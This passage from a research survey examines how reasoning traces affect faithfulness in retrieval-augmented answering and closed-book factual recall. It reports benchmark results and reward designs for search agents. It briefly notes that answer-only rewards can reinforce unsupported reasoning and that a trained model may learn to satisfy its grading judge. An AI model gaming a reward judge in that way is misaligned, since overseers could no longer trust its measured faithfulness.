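| Sufficient | Right facts, wrong inference | 25.6% | It concluded that a director born in 1936 was older than one born in 1923 |
| Sufficient | Sound reasoning, different answer | 5.7% | Nolan and Anguiano |

Faulty reasoning over sufficient evidence therefore accounts for 42% of the errors, while answers that contradict the model's own reasoning account for only about 6%. Correct answers without sufficient evidence were also rare (16 of 261 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and none of 93 on MuSiQue). But this count misses cases like the Kansas question, where the model had sufficient evidence but misused it.

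### Three links in a search agent's trace

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, score the steps themselves, whether or not the answer is right. Their main subject is Search-R1, a Qwen2.5-7B model that alternates between reasoning and searching Wikipedia. Its training rewarded it only when its final answer exactly matched the reference. They measure three links:

- **Information to reasoning:** Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the retrieved text and the reasoning that follows it. It fails reasoning that ignores or contradicts the text, or makes claims the text doesn't support.
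- **Reasoning to query:** Claude judges whether the next search query is a sensible response to the reasoning just before it. A smaller model also tests whether the reasoning strictly implies the query.
- **Reasoning to answer:** A program checks whether the final answer appears in the last block of reasoning.

The table gives HotpotQA results for 7B agents, with Claude's scores for the first two links. DeSA is another search agent trained by reinforcement learning.

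| Agent | Accuracy | Information to reasoning | Reasoning to query | Reasoning to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3% | 0.564 | 0.817 | 0.774 |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 0.586 | 0.808 | 0.912 |
| Search-R1 with a format reward | 43.6% | 0.236 | 0.827 | 0.122 |
| DeSA | 42.4% | 0.160 | 0.256 | 0.485 |

Search-R1 and ReSearch usually searched for the information their reasoning required, but often failed to use what they found. Accuracy was a poor indicator of how well the agents used information, since it varied by only 3 points across the four agents while their scores for using information ranged from 0.160 to 0.586.

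A trace can score low without containing false claims. The version of Search-R1 with a format reward often searched again without writing anything about the documents, until it reached the search limit and had to answer. It may still have used the documents, since a model can draw on text in its context without discussing it. The scores therefore measure how well the trace accounts for the evidence, and only indirectly whether the evidence influenced the answer.

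*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) looks at influence more directly by estimating how often a model's answer depends on a given written step. Steps were necessary 88% of the time for o4-mini on school mathematics problems and 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but less than 18% for general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4. These tasks had no retrieved documents, so the rates may differ in RAG. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) tested questions with documents and found that small reasoning models made more unsupported statements in their traces than in their answers, so some bad steps evidently do not harm the answer.

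### Why a reward for the answer leaves the steps free

Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts at a task and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When the reward depends only on the final answer, the steps before it are not scored.

Suppose a model answers the Mother Love Bone question five times and gets it right four times, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4. A common training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), subtracts the average from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. Each correct attempt gets a score of (1 − 0.8) / 0.4 = +0.5, and the wrong one gets −2.

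That single number applies to the whole attempt. If one correct attempt misread the passages and answered "Malfunkshun" from memory, training reinforces the misreading as much as the sound reasoning in the other three. If the wrong attempt identified Andrew Wood and his earlier band but then wrote "Pearl Jam", training discourages its good steps too.

Over many questions, careful reasoning should still receive more reward than unsupported guessing, because guesses are right less often. But this advantage is small when the model can answer from memory or by a shortcut, as it often can on HotpotQA.

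### Rewarding the steps

He and colleagues' system, TIRESRAG-R1, adds three rewards to the one for the answer. After answering, the model may reconsider, search again and give a second answer. The total is

R = A + a × (0.6 × T + 0.3 × S + 0.3 × C)

A is the word overlap between the final answer and the reference. T is a score from 0 to 1 for the reasoning, and S is 1 if the material is sufficient and 0 if not; Qwen3-8B assigns both. C is +1 if the second answer corrects a wrong one, −1 if it replaces a correct one, and 0 otherwise. The weight a stays near 1 for most of training and falls steeply about 90% of the way through, so that the answer counts most at the end.

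Zhou and colleagues' system, VERITAS, adds much smaller rewards to Search-R1's training: 0.05 for the link from information to reasoning and 0.02 for the link from reasoning to answer. They didn't reward the link to the query because its scores were already high.

Ren and colleagues' system, ARENA, receives 10 to 20 paragraphs rather than searching for them. It lists the useful ones, writes an analysis and then answers. It earns one point each for correct format, an exact answer and the right list of paragraphs, with half a point for a partly right list. If all three are perfect, it earns a bonus of 10 points.

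The table applies these formulas to three hypothetical outputs. It assumes that the evidence is sufficient, the judges make no mistakes and the model gives only one answer.

| System | Sound reasoning, right answer | Unsupported reasoning, right answer | Sound reasoning, contradictory answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| TIRESRAG-R1, early in training | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
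| VERITAS | 1.07 | 1.02 | 0.05 |
| ARENA | 13 | 13 | 2 |

ARENA never scores the analysis, so the Kansas trace would earn the full reward. Its rewards encourage the model to choose the right passages, but not to reason correctly from them. TIRESRAG-R1 gives the most weight to reasoning, and sound reasoning with a wrong answer earns nearly half the full reward. He et al. therefore add a penalty when the reasoning and answer scores diverge.

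They also removed the parts of their system one at a time. These are average exact-match scores over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle.

| Training of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 33.8% |
| Full TIRESRAG-R1 | 39.3% |
| Without the reasoning reward (T) | 34.3% |
| Without the second-answer reward (C) | 31.5% |
| Without the sufficiency reward (S) | 31.4% |
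| Without the question filter | 16.4% |

Of the three added rewards, the one for sufficient material mattered most, which fits the finding that missing information was the most common cause of error. But the method is fragile because it depends on a filter that drops questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong. GRPO learns by comparing rewards, so it can't learn from questions where every answer gets the same reward. Without the filter, training collapsed and accuracy fell to half that of plain GRPO.

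TIRESRAG-R1 achieved its gains with shorter reasoning and fewer searches than plain GRPO, averaging 274 tokens and 2.35 searches per question compared with 324 and 2.93. These ablations measure only answers, though, so they don't show whether the reasoning became more faithful.

The VERITAS ablations measure both, and the table gives averages over seven question sets. The scores for using information come from a smaller judge, a 14B model trained on Claude's verdicts, so they are not comparable with those in the earlier table.

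| Reward | Accuracy | Information to reasoning | Reasoning to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only (Search-R1) | 43.1% | 0.608 | 0.808 |
| Answer and use of information | 44.7% | 0.697 | 0.869 |
| Answer and link to the answer | 43.9% | 0.652 | 0.865 |
| All three | 44.5% | 0.693 | 0.870 |

Rewarding the use of information gave the best accuracy and also strengthened the link to the answer, although nothing rewarded that link directly. The gain in accuracy is small but probably not due to chance, since three repeat runs scored between 44.2% and 44.6%. The improvement in faithfulness is harder to interpret because the same 14B judge gave the rewards and graded the results, so the model may partly have learned what that judge accepts. The improvement was also uneven. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the score for using information rose only from 0.349 to 0.354.

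ARENA reached 62.8% accuracy on HotpotQA and 40.0% on MuSiQue, compared with 53.4% and 33.2% for plain GRPO. Its main ablation removes only a change that stabilises training, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the reward for choosing passages, the bonus or the output format.

### Whether faithfulness costs accuracy

VERITAS used its extra rewards only after one full pass through the training data. When Zhou and colleagues rewarded the use of information from the start, the score for information use rose to 0.766 instead of 0.697, but accuracy was 43.3% instead of 44.7%. The earlier reward therefore removed the gain in accuracy, leaving the model about as accurate as Search-R1 without any extra reward.

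Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, address the question directly, and their answer is no for models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their system, CRAFT, receives a fixed set of documents and writes a plan, a list of documents to cite, its reasoning and an answer. A program rewards correct format, citations and answers. A judge model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, then makes four checks:

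- The reasoning follows the plan.
- It cites only the listed documents.
- Those documents support its claims.
- The answer follows from the reasoning.

The share of checks passed is a further reward. For evaluation, the judge instead gives each trace a single pass or fail, and faithfulness is the share of traces that pass. The table shows accuracy and then faithfulness for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
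|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8%, 58.5% | 56.5%, 83.3% | 57.9%, 76.9% |
| All rewards except the judge's | 51.5%, 82.0% | 62.5%, 94.8% | 76.5%, 94.7% |
| All rewards | 53.1%, 83.9% | 64.1%, 96.3% | 78.2%, 96.8% |

The judge's reward raised both measures by 1.5 to 2.1 points on every set. It did the same with three simpler output formats, so there is no sign of a trade-off at this size. But most of the improvement came from the other rewards. On MuSiQue, the judge's reward accounts for only 1.6 of the 17.3 points gained in accuracy.

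The evidence for smaller models is weaker. The 1.5B and 3B versions improved on their untrained base models, but that comparison can't separate the effect of the judge's reward from that of the rest of the training. The 0.5B version stayed close to zero, apparently because the format was too complex for it.

As with VERITAS, the same judge rewarded and graded the traces, but here there is better evidence that its verdicts are sound. Two human annotators checked 500 MuSiQue traces, and the judge's verdicts matched their labels on 93% of individual checks.

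One of the simpler formats asks only for reasoning and an answer. Training in that format used no judge and rewarded only correct format and correct answers. Faithfulness still rose from 76.5% to 81.7% on MuSiQue and from 86.7% to 91.3% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and fell by less than a point on HotpotQA. Rewarding answers without checking the reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily make the reasoning less faithful.

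In the same experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the documents fixed and trained another version to write only the answer, with rewards for format and correctness. The version that wrote out its reasoning before answering was more accurate than this one on 2WikiMultiHopQA (73.6% versus 60.3%) and HotpotQA (60.9% versus 59.8%), but less accurate on MuSiQue (46.2% versus 50.0%).

### Summaries that should add nothing

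Summarisation is a stricter test of faithfulness, because the output should contain nothing beyond the source. Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, has models summarise more than 7,700 articles and uses its own detector to find unsupported content. In results published shortly after its release, Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were also above 10%, while the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. These models differ in far more than reasoning, so the ranking can't show that reasoning caused the errors.

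Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, got a different ranking. Across eight datasets, GPT-5 produced more faithful summaries than the non-reasoning GPT-4.1, according to two automatic measures. But when they raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high, faithfulness declined on all three datasets they tested, while similarity to human-written summaries stayed about the same.

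They also varied the reasoning budget of Gemini 2.5 Flash, including a setting with no reasoning. AlignScore and SummaC automatically measure how well the source supports a summary, and higher scores mean better support.

| Measure | Source | No reasoning | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | News articles | 0.492 | 0.616 | 0.528 |
| AlignScore | Scientific papers | 0.878 | 0.976 | 0.747 |
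| AlignScore | Scientific tables | 0.989 | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| SummaC | News articles | 0.322 | 0.328 | 0.318 |
| SummaC | Scientific papers | 0.483 | 0.476 | 0.532 |
| SummaC | Scientific tables | 0.307 | 0.294 | 0.296 |

AlignScore results were better with a small reasoning budget than with none or a large one on every dataset. SummaC results don't confirm this pattern, and for scientific papers the largest budget had the best SummaC score but the worst AlignScore. Since each dataset had only 100 documents, the safest interpretation is that larger budgets don't steadily improve the scores.

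Automatic graders can overrate faithfulness. A GPT-based judge rated the faithfulness of five systems at 4.96 to 4.99 out of 5, while human ratings ranged from 3.98 to 4.42. The humans rated GPT-5 highest for faithfulness but lowest for conciseness.

The newer *HalluWorld* (2026) tests Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 with and without reasoning, asking questions about a supplied context rather than requesting summaries. On questions that the models could answer by reading carefully, reasoning cut the hallucination rate from 2.8% to 1.1% for Sonnet and from 3.7% to 1.7% for Opus. On questions about what would happen next, it raised the rate from 19.7% to 24.0% for Sonnet and from 20.1% to 25.2% for Opus. The paper suggests the effects differ because a longer trace gives a model more chances to invent plausible intermediate events when predicting, while careful reading only requires it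 to recover what the text states.

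## Recalling facts without documents

Reasoning also helps with closed-book questions, even those that ask for a single fact and need no deduction. Part of the benefit comes from extra computation, and part from related facts that the model writes down before it answers. But reasoning rarely produces facts that the model did not learn in training, and a reasoning trace that contains a false fact is more likely to end in a wrong answer.

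Reasoning has no obvious benefit when a model recalls facts without documents. A question such as "What year was Mary Engle Pennington inducted into the National Inventors Hall of Fame?" has no steps to work through. The model should be able to give the year if its parameters contain it, and deliberation won't supply the year if they don't.

However, a model can store a fact and still fail to produce it because it does too little computation before answering. These compute-limited errors look like missing knowledge. A model generates each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers. If it answers immediately, it has a single pass to get from the wording of the question to the first token of the answer, and a weak association may not be enough. Writing a trace first gives the model many more passes and adds text to the context, some of which may be more strongly associated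 with the answer than the question is.

### Reasoning switched on and off

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. All three can run with reasoning on or off, so the stored knowledge is the same in both conditions. The models answered the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which uses fixed question templates, such as who wrote a certain book or whom a certain person married.

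Their main measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model gives n answers to a question and c of them are correct, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the probability that all k chosen answers are wrong. Suppose 5 of 100 answers to a question are correct. Then pass@1 is 5%, pass@10 is 42% and pass@50 is 97%. A benchmark score is the average over all questions, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

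Gekhman and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both benchmarks, and the gap often widened as k increased. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, reasoning nearly doubled the score. Without reasoning, the models did not catch up within 100 attempts. They should catch up given enough attempts if reasoning only makes likely answers more likely, so the researchers conclude that reasoning brings out answers that are otherwise effectively unreachable.

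A high pass@100 doesn't mean that the model could pick the right answer from its own samples, because the grader has the correct answer to check against and the model does not. A model can also score well by guessing widely, since 100 varied guesses at a year will often include the right one. Guessing is less likely to work on EntityQuestions, because Gekhman and colleagues chose four question types with many possible answers. Reasoning also improved results on those questions.

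The gains do not seem to come from breaking questions into parts. In SimpleQA Verified, 903 of the 1,000 questions need only one step. Reasoning helped no more on the questions labelled as multi-step or as requiring reasoning than on the rest, though there are too few of them to rule out a difference. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it is unclear whether reasoning helped on these questions at all.

### Filler text in place of a trace

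To test whether extra computation helps by itself, Gekhman and colleagues replaced each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model answer from there.

| What came before the answer | Accuracy, SimpleQA Verified | Accuracy, EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reasoning off) | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think.", repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
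| The model's own trace | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The last row leaves out 25 questions from the first benchmark and 39 from the second, so the comparison with it is approximate. Still, meaningless text seems to produce most of the gain when the model gives only one answer. It does less well over many attempts, and it fell short of real reasoning at every length tested.

Gekhman and colleagues ran a control to test whether the model simply works better in reasoning mode, perhaps because it had more training in that mode. They put "Let me think." in the trace only once. The model was still in reasoning mode but did consistently worse than with the repeated version, so the additional length matters.

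The Pennington question shows the same pattern. The model answered 2019 with reasoning off and 2018, the correct year, with reasoning on, although its trace only restated the question and planned a web search it could not run. It also answered 2018 with repeated filler, but answered incorrectly with a single "Let me think."

On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit of filler grew up to about 2,048 tokens and then declined at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384, which is in line with the limited return from greater reasoning effort. Filler helps DeepSeek V3 as well as Gemini. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found in *Reading Between the Dots* that it raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72% on questions that add a number to a remembered fact, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93.

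### Related facts as a route to the answer

When Gekhman and colleagues read the real traces, they found few logical derivations. The model mostly listed candidate answers, described possible searches, and recalled facts about the topic. The researchers suspected that recalling these facts makes the answer easier to retrieve, an effect they call factual priming. The name comes from psychology, where thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to recall.

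They tested this by separating the facts from the rest of the trace:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro lists the factual statements in the trace.
2. A filter removes statements that only repeat the question.
3. Another filter removes any statement that gives away the answer. It runs once for the correct answer and once for the answer that the model actually gave.
4. Gemini 2.5 Flash answers the question again with the remaining list, either as extra context with reasoning off or in place of its trace with reasoning on.

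In both versions, the facts helped considerably more than filler of the same length. With reasoning off, a short list of facts recovered most of the pass@k gain from reasoning. On EntityQuestions, the list worked as well as the full reasoning trace and used far fewer tokens.

The third step still lets through facts that mention the answer without linking it to the question, so the list might contain a hint. Gekhman and colleagues therefore tried a stricter filter that removed every mention of the correct answer. The benefit shrank, but the facts still worked considerably better than filler.

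In one worked example, researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to name the 10th king of Nepal. With reasoning off, it answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then removed the statement about the 10th king and gave the model the rest of the list with reasoning off, and it again named Birendra. When they replaced the list with filler of the same length, it named the seventh king, Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah.

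This is a favourable case for factual priming. Besides bringing the topic to mind, a numbered list of nine kings rules out nine candidates and reduces the question to who came after the ninth. Facts about an inventor's career would not narrow down the year of an award in the same way. The filler and priming experiments also used only Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the relative importance of the two effects may differ in other models.

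### False facts in the trace

The facts a model recalls may be false. A wrong name in the model's list of kings, for example, could have led it to a wrong answer. To measure this risk, Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, this time with web search, to check each fact separately in all 100 traces for each question. They excluded traces with no facts, or none that the checker could judge true or false, and called each remaining trace clean if all its facts were correct.

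On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of clean traces ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of traces containing at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. The filter had already removed statements that gave the model's own answer, so the difference does not arise simply from counting wrong answers as false facts.

Question difficulty could still explain the link between flawed traces and wrong answers, because a model that knows little about a topic will make more mistakes in both. So the researchers compared clean and flawed traces for the same question, using only questions with at least ten traces of each kind. They plotted the share of correct answers from flawed traces against the share from clean ones and fitted a line. A slope of 1 would suggest no difference. The slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions, so flawed traces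 ended in correct answers less often even on the same question, but the difference was much smaller than in the pooled figures.

Even this smaller difference may be partly an artefact. A share based on as few as ten traces is imprecise, and random error in the clean shares would pull the slope below 1 even if false facts did no harm. Longer traces are also more likely to include a false fact, and may end in wrong answers for other reasons. The checker could also be too strict, because it was told to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence. A manual check found no mistakes, but it covered only 20 verdicts. To show that false facts cause wrong answers, the researchers would have to insert them into otherwise sound traces.

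If clean traces are more reliable, a system could generate several traces and answer only from the clean ones. Gekhman and colleagues simulated such a system with the traces they already had. For each question, they discarded the traces that failed a test and calculated the probability that a randomly chosen remaining trace would give the correct answer.

| Traces kept | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
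|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Only those that state facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Only those whose facts are all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

On SimpleQA Verified, two-thirds of the improvement came from requiring the trace to contain any facts at all, which needs no fact-checking. The last row depends on a checker with web search. A system with web search could look up the answer directly, so the result is more useful for training, where developers could reward traces with correct facts, than for answering closed-book questions. Deployed systems usually have documents to compare claims with, so checking claims there is a different problem.

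Without an outside source, selecting the right answer is much harder. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal state at the end of its trace, whether the answer would be correct. It predicted well which questions the model could answer. But given one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, it ranked the correct one higher only about 65% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 64% for Ministral-3-8B. Choosing the highest-scoring answer worked about as well as choosing the most common one, and both methods fell far short of the model's pass@k.

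### Facts that models store but cannot recall

These experiments show that models give some wrong answers about facts they have stored, but not how many. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to measure this for 13 models. They built a benchmark called WikiProfile from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia articles, such as Oasis playing their first gig at the Boardwalk club.

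The study counts a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in a context like the one where it probably appeared in the training data. The prompt contains the start of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before the key name or date, and the model either completes the sentence or answers a question about it. Reasoning is turned off, and success at either task is enough.

A model knows a fact if it can answer all four questions about it without the article: two wordings of a direct question (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two of a reverse question (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). The model attempts each question eight times and succeeds if more than half of its answers are right, excluding answers that are not clearly right or wrong. A model recalls a fact if it both encodes and knows it.

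| Profile | Encoded? | Known without reasoning? | Known with reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with reasoning | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they could not recall 25–33% of them. That range comes from the paper's introduction; its results section and a later summary by Calderon and Yona (2026), in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, give 26–34%. Even with reasoning, the models could not recall 11–12%. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, and at most about 20% of missed facts that were not encoded.

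Larger models store more facts but cannot always retrieve them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that models failed to encode fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Models still failed to recall many of the newly encoded facts, and recall failures peaked at 40% without reasoning and 33% with it.

Reasoning helps most where direct recall is weakest. The table shows the share of encoded facts that each model recalled. Popular facts come from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages, and rare facts come from the least visited fifth.

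| Model | Type of fact or question | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Popular facts | 84.6% | 95.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Rare facts | 63.3% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5 | Direct questions | 82.9% | about 95% |
| GPT-5 | Reverse questions | 74% | about 93% |

Reverse questions were harder only when models had to produce the answer. When choosing from four options, most models did at least as well on reverse questions as on direct ones. They had evidently stored the connection but could not always retrieve it.

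Calderon and colleagues also considered whether reasoning merely makes answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be right by chance. If so, models that reason should answer fewer questions correctly nearly every time. But with reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and the other models trained to reason answered more questions this consistently. Gemma models with 4 billion or more parameters, which were not trained to reason and did so only because of a prompt, got more questions right at least once but fewer right consistently. Telling a model to think step by step is therefore not equivalent to using a reasoning model, although the two groups of models also differ in size and training data.

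### How far the WikiProfile figures generalise

The figure of 95–98% applies to facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers very probably include it in their training data, so even small models had a fair chance of storing the facts. This choice also makes encoding look more complete than it would for facts from local newspapers, specialist reports or a company's internal files. Even the "rare" facts in the study are rare only compared with other facts in Wikipedia.

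The bias probably also inflates the apparent value of reasoning, because reasoning recovers a much larger share of encoded facts than of unencoded ones. Suppose it recovers 50% of the encoded facts that a model misses and 10% of the unencoded ones. It then recovers almost half of all the missed facts if nearly all of them are encoded, but 18% if only a fifth are.

The definitions also widen the gap between storage and recall. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. A model that answers both direct questions correctly but misses one reverse question counts as failing to recall the fact, even though most users would only ask the direct question. The encoding test also supplies an average of more than 100 words of context, which may contain clues to the answer, so some facts that count as encoded could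 be informed guesses. The researchers tried to prevent this by selecting answers that are hard to guess.

A later experiment on ordinary question sets supports the general finding. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families the first token of the correct answer and let them generate the rest. On English questions whose answers were at least two tokens long, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors.

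The first token is also a clue, since someone who knows that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" might guess Paris. But the models could often find the same answers by reasoning, without the clue. Given 16 step-by-step attempts at each question, Llama-3.1-8B found the right answer at least once for 77% of the errors that the first token corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. For the 70B version, the figures were 62% and 47%.

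Sok and colleagues also compared the correct first token with a wrong one that suited the question equally well and to which the model had given about the same probability. The four models in this test continued the correct token with more confidence in 60–67% of cases, so their confidence partly distinguishes correct starts from wrong ones. However, Llama-3.1-8B was usually more confident in its own wrong start than in the correct one, so searching through possible first characters helped little. Sok and colleagues suggest that choosing the right start requires outside evidence, such as retrieved documents.

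### Prompting and training for recall

Developers have trained reasoning models mostly on mathematics and code, so these models may not reason in the most useful way when recalling facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) first tested whether a prompt could help. They ran four reasoning models on two closed-book question sets with reasoning blocked, with default reasoning, and with the added instruction "think step-by-step". They tested GPT-5.2 only in the last two conditions. Another model extracted the main answer from each response, and the response counted as correct if that answer contained a reference answer.

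| Model | Question set | Reasoning blocked | Default reasoning | With added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | TriviaQA | 45.2% | 60.1% | 61.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Natural Questions | 24.6% | 30.7% | 32.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | TriviaQA | 41.4% | 55.1% | 56.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | Natural Questions | 23.1% | 28.0% | 28.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | TriviaQA | 11.8% | 12.7% | 12.8% |
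| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Natural Questions | 6.8% | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | TriviaQA | not tested | 90.8% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.2, medium effort | Natural Questions | not tested | 57.0% | 58.1% |

Blocking the trace lowered scores by an average of 6.9 points but barely changed the smallest model's score, perhaps because that model has few stored facts to recover. The drop may overstate the value of reasoning, because these models learned to write a trace before answering and may do poorly when forced to skip it. Adding the instruction raised scores by an average of only 0.8 points. Ma and Hewitt argue that the models by default reason worse about facts than about mathematics, since the instruction did not help three of the four models on a mathematics test. But it raised GPT-5.2's mathematics score from 90.4% to 91.6%, as much as it did on the factual questions.

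Training had a larger effect. Ma and Hewitt used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss-20b for correct answers to TriviaQA questions, without scoring its reasoning traces. By the same measure, accuracy on new TriviaQA questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, whereas fine-tuning the original model on its own correct traces raised it only to 63.8%. Reinforcement learning also improved accuracy on datasets the model had not trained on, from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions and from 25.5% to 27.6% on HotpotQA. Exact-match scores on TriviaQA rose much more, from 36.5% to 63.6%, but much of that gain probably came from shorter, better formatted answers.

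It isn't clear that the model learned to reason better. The average trace on TriviaQA grew only from 94 to 107 tokens, and Ma and Hewitt saw no consistent improvement when they read the traces. Often the trained model just reached the correct answer sooner. Asked who wrote "Plain Tales from the Hills", the original model considered Rabindranath Tagore and then reasoned its way to "Abdul Hamid". The trained model immediately wrote "Rudyard Kipling".

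Training can improve recall without any reasoning. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on models that had to answer directly, and removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training questions. Accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 30.2% to 46.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 34.6% to 49.6% for Qwen2.5-72B. In three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, this training helped more than prompting the original model to reason step by step.

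The training seems to have made the model rank correct answers higher among its likely responses. The trained model often did as well in one or two attempts as the original did in 16 or 32, but the gap was much smaller at 256 attempts. The trained model also correctly answered 6–13% of the Natural Questions items that the original never got right in 128 attempts. Some of these may be lucky guesses, but they suggest that even many wrong answers in a row do not prove that a model lacks a fact.

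*From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined the two approaches by training models to write out linking facts before answering. However, the models also received some retrieved facts, so the gains do not measure closed-book recall alone.

Neither form of training made a clear difference on SimpleQA. Ma and Hewitt's model went from 3.5% to 4.1%, a statistically insignificant change, and the three smaller models of Yang, Zang and colleagues stayed between about 4% and 5%. Reinforcement learning needs occasional correct answers to reward, and these models produced almost none. The models may have stored the missing answers in a form that training could not help them recall, or they may never have stored them.

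## How much reasoning is enough

Turning reasoning on usually makes closed-book answers more accurate, but making the reasoning longer adds little further accuracy. Longer reasoning mainly changes how often the model answers, and in many models it produces more wrong answers. Extra reasoning is more useful when the model can search while it reasons.

Most of the evidence comes from a study by Zhao and colleagues, first published in September 2025 and later revised. They tested six models with and without reasoning, and 14 with shorter and longer reasoning.

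### From no reasoning to a little

The table shows the six models' results on 800 SimpleQA questions. With reasoning on, the models produced short traces, with average lengths ranging from about 190 to 620 tokens. The last column, calculated from the other two, shows the share of attempted answers that were correct.

| Model | Accuracy, off → on | Wrong-answer rate, off → on | Correct given attempted, off → on |
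|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 45% → 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 15% → 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 30% → 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 38% → 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 5% → 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 8% → 9% |

GPT-5 clearly recalled more with reasoning, since it gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash also nearly doubled its accuracy, but mostly by answering more often. It abstained on 29.5% of the questions instead of 58.3%, and its answers were hardly more reliable. The Qwen3 models recalled nothing extra and made fewer errors because they abstained more.

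The models are not strictly comparable with each other because their prompts differed. Zhao and colleagues told most of them to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". They dropped this instruction for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 because both models declined more than 80% of the questions when given it.

Reasoning helped more on FRAMES, a set of 824 questions that often require combining several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 14.6% to 64.9%, and Qwen3-8B's from 8.3% to 17.0%. Without reasoning, GPT-5 had declined to answer 75% of the questions, so part of its gain came from attempting more of them. But the share of its attempts that were correct also rose, from 58% to 81%.

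### From a little to a lot

Zhao and colleagues lengthened the reasoning traces in three ways. They varied the effort setting from low to high. They set token budgets of 256 to 2,048 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and 1,024 to 4,096 for Claude Sonnet 4. For the distilled DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models, they added "Wait" up to 12 times.

All 14 models answered questions from SimpleQA, FRAMES and FACTS Parametric. FACTS Parametric reflects what ordinary users want to know, with questions such as "highest hockey stadium in india". GPT-4o mini graded the answers, and its grades disagreed with human grades in only 2 of 300 sampled cases.

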